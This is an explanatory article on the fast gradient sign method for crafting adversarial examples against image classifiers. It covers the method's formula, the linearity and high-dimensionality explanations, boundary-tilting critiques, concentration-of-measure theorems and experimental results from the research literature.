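# The fast gradient sign method: linearity, high dimensions and the nearest class

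## What does the fast gradient sign method do to an input?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way to make a trained neural network mislabel an input. It changes every feature of the input, such as every pixel of an image, by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the network's error. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model mislabel it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and proposed that it works because networks behave almost linearly and their inputs have very many dimensions. A later hypothesis is that the step moves an input into the nearest class, so similar classes, such as cat and dog, are the easiest to confuse.

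Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include cats, frogs and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet has more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, and its best-known version, from an annual contest, has 1,000 classes.

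### From an image to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per feature. An MNIST digit has 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 (three colour values for each pixel), and a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528. Each image is a point in the input space, which has one axis per feature. The classifier maps each point to a list of scores called logits, one per class, and labels the image with the class that has the highest logit.

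The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so the probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%.

Training a network requires a single measure of how wrong it is, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define this loss as minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. For the cat photograph it is 0.35. The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

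A margin is the true class's logit minus another class's logit. Here the margins are 1 against dog and 3 against truck. The predicted label changes when any margin falls below zero. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where they tie for the highest logit.

The loss only partly determines the predicted label. If the loss is below 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the model still predicts it. With three classes, a loss above 1.10 means the true class has less than a third of the probability, so the model predicts another class. Between those values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. FGSM targets the loss, so it affects the margins between classes only indirectly.

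### Two gradients

A gradient lists, for each number in some set, how fast the loss would change if that number rose a little. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable parameters. The optimiser shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves the images unchanged. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack as the same kind of optimisation, but with the weights fixed and the input changed to raise the loss.

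Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per feature. A large positive entry means that brightening that pixel would increase the loss a lot; a small negative one means that darkening it would increase the loss a little. The attacker must know the network's weights to compute this gradient, so Inkawhich classes FGSM as a white-box attack in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library.

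### How large is a change?

"Slightly" needs a measure, and the choice of measure determines the shape of the attack. A norm assigns a size to a list of numbers. For the list (2, −3, 6):

- the max norm is the largest absolute value, 6;
- the Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7;
- the sum-of-absolute-values norm is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11.

FGSM limits the max norm of the perturbation, so no feature may change by more than a set amount, ε, but any number of features may change by the full ε. The permitted inputs therefore fill a box around the original input, which is a square with two features and a cube with three.

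Goodfellow and colleagues justified this limit by the precision of the sensor. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel and discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier's output should not change when every pixel moves by less than that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same limit to approximate what looks the same to a person, but note that fuller notions of perceptual similarity still need to be developed.

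How large a given ε is depends on the scale of the features. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) used an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, so each pixel could change by a quarter of its range, and the change was plainly visible. The paper justified this large value by noting that an MNIST pixel encodes little more than ink or no ink, and that people could still read the altered digits without difficulty.

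### The step

The whole attack fits in one line, where x is the input, y its true label, θ the weights and L the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. In order, the attacker does the following.

1. Run the network forward on x to get the logits and the softmax probabilities.
2. Compute the loss at the true label y.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the input, leaving the weights alone. This yields one number per feature.
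4. Keep only the sign of each number: +1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero.
5. Multiply by ε and add the result to x.
6. Clip the outcome: return any feature that has left the valid range to the edge of that range.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the formula leaves out clipping, which is applied in practice because an image can't contain pixels brighter than white or darker than black. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Machine Learning Phases of Matter* (2019) checks each component of the input in turn against an upper and a lower bound.

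For example, an input might have three features, (0.50, 0.05, 0.30), each restricted to values between 0 and 1, and a gradient of (2, −3, 6). The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1), so with ε = 0.1 the step gives (0.60, −0.05, 0.40). Clipping then raises the middle feature to 0, so it moves by 0.05 instead of the full 0.1. On MNIST, where most pixels are close to pure black or pure white, clipping cancels many of the changes entirely.

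FGSM doesn't check whether the network's label has changed. It always uses its full perturbation budget, whether the decision boundary is right next to the input or well outside the box of allowed inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore calls the output a candidate adversarial image until the network misclassifies it.

### Why the sign and not the gradient itself?

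The fast gradient sign method uses the signs of the gradient's entries and discards their sizes, even though the sizes show which pixels matter most. Under a max-norm limit, the resulting step increases the loss as much as possible, provided that the loss is linear inside the box of allowed changes.

Write g for the gradient and δ for the perturbation. If the loss is linear, δ raises it by

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

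Each term depends only on its own δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Since δᵢ must lie between −ε and ε, the product gᵢδᵢ is largest at the end of that range with the same sign as gᵢ, where it equals ε|gᵢ|. The largest possible total gain is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, the same expression that Mądry and colleagues' lecture notes give for a linear model. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

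In the three-feature example, the sign step gains 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 before clipping. A perturbation proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, gains only 0.82 because it leaves most of the allowed change to the first two features unused. Clipping reduces the sign step's gain to 0.95. If this input were the cat photograph, which has a loss of 0.35, the clipped step would raise the loss to about 1.30. A three-class network must have changed its label by the time the loss passes 1.10.

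The best step depends on the norm. If the limit applies to Euclidean length, a large move in one feature leaves less room for the others, and the best direction is the gradient's. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, list this variant, due to Miyato and colleagues, beside FGSM as another one-step method. At the Euclidean length of the example's sign step, 0.17, a step along the gradient would gain 1.21 instead of 1.1, but it would shift the third feature by 0.15 and so leave the box.

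For a linear model with two classes, the sign step is exact. The loss depends on a single margin that is linear in the input, so the gradient points in the same direction everywhere, as *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction over the course of the step. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point, so its success depends on local linearity, meaning how close the logits are to linear, and the gradient to constant, over the length of the perturbation.

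### A panda and a gibbon

The demonstration that made the method famous used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, and a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to its own scale. A person cannot see the difference between the original photograph and the altered one.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, GoogLeNet classifies the original picture as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as "gibbon" with 99.3%. It classifies the pattern of signs alone as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. That low figure makes it unlikely that the perturbation is a faint picture of a gibbon. The perturbation seems to work only when added to the image for which the attacker computed it. One picture doesn't show how often the method succeeds,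 so the paper also reports error rates over whole test sets.

### Untargeted, targeted and iterative attacks

Basic FGSM is untargeted. It pushes the input away from the true label, and any wrong label counts as a success. Nobody chose "gibbon" as the label the network should output, for example. A targeted attack aims at a particular label. The one-step version in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* subtracts ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss computed at the target label, x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_target)), which raises the target's probability.

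An iterative attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can adjust its direction where the loss is not linear. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each step, then clipped the image to keep every pixel in the valid range and within ε of its original value. With ε = 8, their rule gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach that limit.

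Mądry and colleagues identified this scheme as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation, and ran it from many random starting points in the box. They describe both attacks as ways of trying to find the point in the box where the loss is highest, with FGSM taking a single step. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending networks against attackers who can see only a network's output scores, still defines its gradient attacks in these two forms.

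### What researchers believed before 2014

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, about a year before FGSM appeared. They chose a wrong label in advance and searched for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that would produce it, keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They couldn't solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss at the chosen label. This required a separate optimisation for each image, whereas FGSM needs one pass of backpropagation.

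The search succeeded on every sample tested, in every network. With changes that are hard to see, it made the ImageNet network AlexNet label a randomly chosen set of photographs as ostriches, though AlexNet had labelled all the originals correctly. On MNIST, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still about 50%, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size. Networks with other architectures or other training data also misclassified many of the altered images.

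This was hard to reconcile with the networks' good performance on new images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in "pockets" of such low probability that a test set almost never contains one, yet are dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies close to practically every image. They said they did not deeply understand how often such inputs occur. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the existing explanations attributed adversarial inputs to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by overfitting. On this view, a highly nonlinear function fitted to too few examples would behave erratically in places.

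One result in the 2013 paper already fitted this account badly. Its MNIST models included plain softmax classifiers with no hidden layers, whose logits are exactly linear in the pixels. An average perturbation of 0.062 per pixel fooled the most accurate of them, compared with 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. A heavy penalty on large weights raised the linear model's figure to 0.14, but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%. A linear function has no bends that could create a pocket, yet the linear model was almost as easy to fool as the deep network.

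## Why do many tiny changes add up in high dimensions?

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input feature xᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and adds a constant b. This gives a single score, w·x + b. The classifier picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The score is the difference between the two logits, so its size is the margin.

Adding a perturbation η to the input gives

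w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker controls only the last term. As with a linear loss, the sign step η = ε · sign(w) makes this term as large as possible, equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* writes this as εmn, where n is the number of features and m is the mean absolute weight. As n increases, the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε, but its effect on the score grows.

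The paper calls this "accidental steganography", after hiding a message in an ordinary picture. A linear model responds only to the pattern that lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If a linear classifier's weights are all either +0.05 or −0.05 and each pixel can change by up to 0.25, each pixel shifts the score by at most 0.0125, but together they can shift it by 9.8. A clean digit with a score of 4.9 would have a 99.3% probability of belonging to its true class. After the full step, its score would be −4.9 and that probability would be 0.7%.

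If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, the perturbation is just as large, but about half the pixels raise the score and half lower it, so the average shift is zero. The typical shift, one standard deviation, is εm√n, or about 0.35 here. Bringing a score of 4.9 down to zero would therefore take a shift of 14 standard deviations.

If the weights are all the same size, the aligned step therefore beats random noise by a factor of √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a colour photograph with 150,528 features. The factor drops to about 0.8√n if the weights follow a bell curve, and to about 3 if only ten pixels have any weight, however large the image. It depends on the number of features that the model uses and the attacker can change. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) makes a similar distinction between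 the dimension of the input space and that of the subspace in which the attacker may move.

### Threes and sevens

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. They trained the model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a gradient sign step with ε = 0.25.

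The sign step is exact for a two-class linear model, so no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. The attacker can use the same pattern of signs for the whole test set, adding it to the digits of one class and subtracting it from those of the other.

This model is linear, like the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled, so curvature cannot explain its failures. The test does not show that the number of pixels causes them either, because every image had 784 pixels.

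### Random noise near a decision boundary

The gap between chosen and random perturbations also appears in deep networks. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a limit on how often noise can cross a flat decision boundary. Suppose the boundary lies at Euclidean distance d from an input, and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input, with r at least d. The chance that the noise changes the label is at most

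½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

Random noise spreads its length over all n directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Noise of length r typically moves the input about r/√n in that direction, so it has to be roughly √n times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it crosses the boundary with any regularity. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, noise five times as long as that perturbation has a chance below 10⁻²⁷ of crossing.

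Sutton and colleagues used a Euclidean version of FGSM, which moves along the gradient itself. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack's perturbation and recorded whether any changed the label. On the three smaller datasets, which include clothing pictures (Fashion MNIST) and German traffic signs, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two existing 1,000-class networks. The table gives results on test images, with medians over pairs of neighbouring classes for the smaller datasets.

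| Images | Features | Fooled by the attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet (VGG19) | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

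Even noise ten times as long as the attack rarely changes an ImageNet label, which fits the theory. The CIFAR-10 figure fits it less well. At ten times the length, the formula allows each sample a chance of about one in ten million of changing the label, so 2,000 samples should almost never include a success. They did for 41% of the images. The boundary may be curved, and it may also be closer than the attack suggests, since the attack searches in a single direction. If the true distance were half the measured one, the chance would be about 0.3% per sample, and 2,000 samples would nearly always include a success.

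In high dimensions, random noise almost never points in a harmful direction, so training on noisy images does little to protect a network against FGSM. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network trained with random changes of ±ε to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that even large training noise gave little protection against attacks and greatly reduced accuracy.

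The theory also covers whole classes of data. In its simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are a short distance apart. The balls overlap heavily, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. Most points of each class are therefore just on their own side of the boundary. With the centres 0.1 apart, evenly filled balls and 3,072 dimensions, the formulas give an accuracy of at least 98.9%. A change of length 0.15 in the right direction can move nearly every point across the boundary, while random noise of up to that length causes an error at most 5.5% of the time.

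The argument depends on the gap between the centres staying fixed as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues also analysed two half-balls that meet along their flat faces with no gap. In that case, points concentrate near the boundary at the same rate as random noise loses its effect, so the chance that noise changes a label never falls to zero. A small fixed margin makes a classifier look stable under random noise, although a chosen perturbation can still fool it.

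### What the formula holds fixed

The shift εmn grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same. With weights of ±0.05 and ε = 0.25, going from 784 features to 150,528 raises the shift from 9.8 to about 1,880. The clean score is also a sum over n features, so there is no obvious reason for it to stay near 4.9 as n grows. If it did, the larger shift would overwhelm the classifier.

The useful quantity is the budget at which the label flips. The step succeeds when ε times the sum of absolute weights exceeds the size of the clean score, so the critical budget for an input is

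|w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

We call this quantity the input's tolerance. Multiplying all the weights and b by ten leaves it unchanged, and n no longer appears in it explicitly. Adding features makes a linear model easier to fool only if the tolerance falls.

Whether the tolerance falls as n grows depends on how the features' contributions to the clean score add up. If every feature contributes evidence for the right class, the score grows in proportion to n, just as the attack does, and the tolerance stays the same. If the contributions mostly cancel, as coin tosses do, the score grows only like √n and the tolerance shrinks like 1/√n. The tolerance shrinks like 1/n only if the clean score doesn't grow at all while the weights keep their size.

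### Enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this objection and tested it in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, and added a little noise to both the original and enlarged images. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, on each version.

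Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the predicted label of 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was 0.16 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so the tolerance per pixel barely moved even though the number of pixels rose 51-fold. However, interpolated pixels carry no new information, so the test doesn't show what happens when higher resolution adds real detail.

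Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the left half and to weight the pixels on the right about equally. An attacker has to change every pixel on the right by half its range to fool it. This turns the right half grey, so a person would no longer be sure of the class either. The required change per pixel is the same whether the image has ten thousand pixels or ten million.

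Tanay and Griffin's last complaint is about the size and look of the perturbations. The changes are visible on MNIST digits but not in the panda image given to GoogLeNet, and the enlarged digits suggest that resolution alone can't account for the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that the logistic regression perturbation was not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin disagreed and showed that the weights look much like the average 3 minus the average 7.

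### Tilted boundaries

Their alternative explanation is that a decision boundary can lie very close to the data without causing errors if it tilts in a direction in which the data hardly vary. For example, if a feature x₁ is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a second feature x₂ is 0 in every image, a classifier with the score x₁ labels everything correctly. So does one with the score x₁ + 100x₂, because the extra term is always zero on real data. But the first classifier has a tolerance of 1 and the second only 1/101, because an attacker can change x₂ even though it never varies in the data.

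Tanay and Griffin measured how far other linear classifiers tilt away from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. In one of their calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

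Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, controls the boundary's tilt. Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on the original 3s and 7s with seven penalty strengths. The angle between the learned boundary and the nearest-centroid boundary was 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and 83 degrees with the weakest. With the weakest penalty, the model also overfitted and the perturbations looked like random noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength.

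The penalty worked only when it was applied directly to the pixels. Another experiment first whitened the data, rescaling it so that every direction had equal variance. The resulting linear classifier had an error rate of just 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it, because whitening had magnified directions that contained almost nothing but rounding error.

All of these models had 784 inputs, so the number of features can't explain the differences between them. The results show that the size of the sum in the εmn formula, compared with the margin, depends on how training distributes the weights. They don't refute the linear account of how an attack works, since that same sum is what makes a tilted linear boundary fail.

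Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, but they did not test this on deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt.

### Weights at the start of training

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the formula differently. Before training, engineers usually give a network random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit. This keeps signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through the layers. A typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, so m shrinks as n grows, and εmn becomes ε√n.

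For a single linear unit with ε = 0.25 and all weights of size 1/√n, the aligned step shifts the output by 7 with 784 inputs and by 97 with 150,528, a 14-fold increase. Random noise of the same size shifts the output by about 0.25 in both cases. If the weights stayed the same size as n grew, the aligned step's effect would increase 192-fold.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for fully connected and convolutional networks at the start of training, almost regardless of their architecture. The sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which measures how much a small sign step raises the loss, grows like √n. The proof assumes that the weights are random and independent with the usual variance, and that each ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, blocks half of its incoming signals. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add shortcuts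 between layers.

Training breaks those assumptions, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. The gradient sum still grew like √n, and the networks became easier to fool, while their accuracy on clean images stayed the same. Training against PGD attacks weakened this growth and, at high strength, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

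Copying pixels made these networks more fragile, while interpolation had made no difference to Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier. This is probably because the training methods differ in how they treat directions in which the data don't vary. When images contain several copies of a pixel, for example, the data never show one copy raised and another lowered. In a linear model, ordinary gradient descent leaves the weights in such a direction at their random starting values, because the training images produce no gradient along it. The support vector machine penalises large weights, which removes the weights in that direction. If this explanation is right, random initial weights are one source of tilted boundaries, and every redundant feature adds another direction that an attacker can use.

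That argument is exact only for linear models, but a measurement by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is consistent with it. They found that gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap grew like √n. They suggested that networks may revert to their initial gradient properties away from the training data.

### When the true rule is known

In the black-and-white problem, fooling the classifier meant changing what the image showed. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) gives a precise way to separate the two. In its setup, a true linear rule w\* determines the labels, and a model has learned weights w. An attack is consistent if it changes the model's label without changing the true rule's score.

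Such an attack can use only the part of w that is perpendicular to w\*. Under a Euclidean limit r, it exists exactly when r times the length of that part is at least |w·x|. Under a max-norm limit, the condition is the same except that the length is replaced by the smallest sum of absolute values that can be reached by subtracting a multiple of w\* from w. If the model has learned the true direction perfectly, both quantities are zero and no consistent attack exists.

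When the input features are independent and follow a bell curve, an exact formula gives the chance that an attack exists. In one example, the inputs have a typical length of 1, the attack can change them by at most a tenth of that length, and the correlation between the learned and true weights is 0.5. The chance is then 22% with 10 features and 98% with 784. Raising the correlation to 0.9 lowers the chance with 784 features only to 78%.

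Higher dimension makes the model more vulnerable here because the features are independent. Their contributions to the score mostly cancel, so the score grows like √n while the attack's effect on it grows like n. Real pixels, however, are strongly correlated. When Vilucchio and colleagues concentrated the variance of the data in a few directions, with the true rule along the strongest, attacks became less likely for every model they considered. Models whose errors lay in low-variance directions were still more vulnerable than the others, consistent with the picture of tilted boundaries. Sparse models, which give most features no weight, can also avoid the growth in vulnerability with dimension.

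More training data helps because it brings the learned weights closer to the true ones. But when the true weights can take any value on a continuous scale, even the best possible estimator is slightly off at any fixed ratio of examples to features, so some consistent attacks always remain.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Other researchers look for the cause in the geometry of the input space. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved theorems that hold for every classifier, linear or not. The proofs use concentration of measure, the fact that in high-dimensional shapes, nearly all points lie in or close to any region that fills half of the space. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, for example, more than 98% of the surface is within 6 degrees of any region that covers half of it.

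For images, the space is a cube in which every pixel runs from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either already misclassified or within Euclidean distance r of another label, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πr²) / (2πr)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrected the exponent used in this version. U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 for a class spread evenly. For such a class, a distance of 1 is enough for more than 99% of images, whatever the dimension. Spread over the pixels, that distance is a typical change of 0.036 each for an MNIST digit but only 0.0026 for a colour photograph. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks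 via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes related theorems by other researchers, which also assume data spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube.

The guarantee is much weaker for the max norm, which FGSM uses. At a budget of 0.1 per pixel it guarantees nothing, even for an evenly spread class, and adding pixels doesn't help. Shafahi and colleagues found that the guarantee couldn't be made much stronger, because some regions of the cube come close to the limit. For example, if a classifier's output depends only on whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey, the average change needed to flip it on evenly spread images is 0.25, however many other pixels there are.

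The larger difficulty is that U is enormous, because neighbouring pixels tend to match, which confines images of a digit to a tiny part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues studied what happens when every MNIST pixel becomes a block of identical pixels. They proved that the robustness of the best possible classifier, relative to the size of the image, doesn't change. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, though. They attributed this to weak training.

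Shafahi and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The two have almost the same number of features, 3,072 and 3,136, and ten classes each. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that image complexity matters more than dimension.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are by fitting a box around the images of each class and tracking how its volume changed with resolution. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average volume was about e^(−0.80n) at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. Even with the smaller exponent, the theorem guarantees an adversarial example only if a typical pixel changes by about half its range, while real attacks need changes of a hundredth or less. The volumes are rough, because there were too few photographs for so many dimensions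 and most of the images were altered copies, but the gap between a half and a hundredth is far too wide for that to matter.

So the theorems don't explain why real image classifiers are fragile. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that higher resolution made networks easier to fool across three collections of images: large photographs of seeds, large photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures. They shrank the images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the larger versions contained real extra detail rather than copied pixels. They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences, and attacked each with a Euclidean form of PGD.

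One network compressed its inputs as JPEGs before classifying them. On the seed images, the mean squared change per pixel that gave it a 90% failure rate fell 4-fold, from 0.000029 at the lowest resolution to 0.0000066 at the highest. For an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the figure fell 30-fold. It would fall 39-fold if tolerance shrank like 1/√n, so the full √n growth in vulnerability looks more like the upper end of a range than a rule. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from how geometry and image data interact or from the architecture of the networks.

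## Are deep networks linear enough for one step to fool them?

A deep network is not a linear function of its input, so the argument about many small changes adding up applies to it only approximately. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) proposed that the approximation is still good enough for an attacker, and that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation".

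Their reason was that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, because such networks are easier to train. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. In older networks this was often the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1 and whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so ten layers of sigmoids shrink the training signal about a million-fold unless large weights make up for it. A ReLU passes a positive input on unchanged, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Goodfellow and colleagues added that engineers tune even sigmoid networks to operate mostly near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight.

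A network of ReLU or maxout units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which the logits are exactly linear. An attacker can therefore rely on the slope at an input for a small step, but not always for a large one. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, then falls with slope −1. At x = 0.5, the slope correctly predicts that a step of 0.4 will raise f by 0.4. It also predicts that a step of 2 will raise f by 2, but that step crosses the bend and lowers f by 1. The hypothesis thus requires only local linearity, in which the slope at the input approximately predicts the change in output over the length of the step.

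### The first error rates

The first evidence was that the attack worked. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 to attack a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. The network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the attack changed each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

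The paper also tested two rival explanations and found evidence against both. If each network failed because of its own quirks, averaging several networks should help, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against the whole ensemble. If networks failed because they never learned what digits look like in general, a model trained to capture the distribution of digits should resist adversarial examples. One such model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, had an error rate of 97.5% on them.

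These error rates fit the linear hypothesis but don't establish it. The attack succeeds whenever the loss is high enough at the end of the step, even if it didn't rise in a straight line along the way. The budget is also a quarter of the pixel range, which is large enough that even a poor linear approximation could succeed.

### A model that is not linear

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore compared these networks with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which has a template for each class. The score for a class falls exponentially with the squared distance between the input and the template, so the network's confidence is high only near its templates. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits made with ε = 0.25. Its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes and 60.6% on clean digits.

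Linearity explains only part of this difference in confidence. A softmax layer with ten classes must give its top class at least 10%, because the ten probabilities add up to one. A confidence of 1.2% is possible only because the RBF outputs don't have to add up to one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, removed this constraint from an ordinary MNIST network by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class. The network's confidence under FGSM fell, although its hidden layers were as linear as before.

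The difference in error rates is also hard to interpret. The sign step isn't the strongest attack on a strongly curved model, so an RBF network might do worse against a better one. The RBF network was also a much weaker classifier even without an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build stronger models from quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every one that was curved enough to resist the attack had high training error. That supports their claim of a trade-off between ease of training and resistance, but they therefore had no curved model as accurate as the maxout networks to compare them with.

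### Logits along the step

The most direct evidence in the 2014 paper is a plot of a maxout network's ten logits. Goodfellow and colleagues made it by moving an image of a handwritten 4 back and forth along its FGSM direction, varying ε. The logits changed linearly with ε over long stretches. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow range around the original, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

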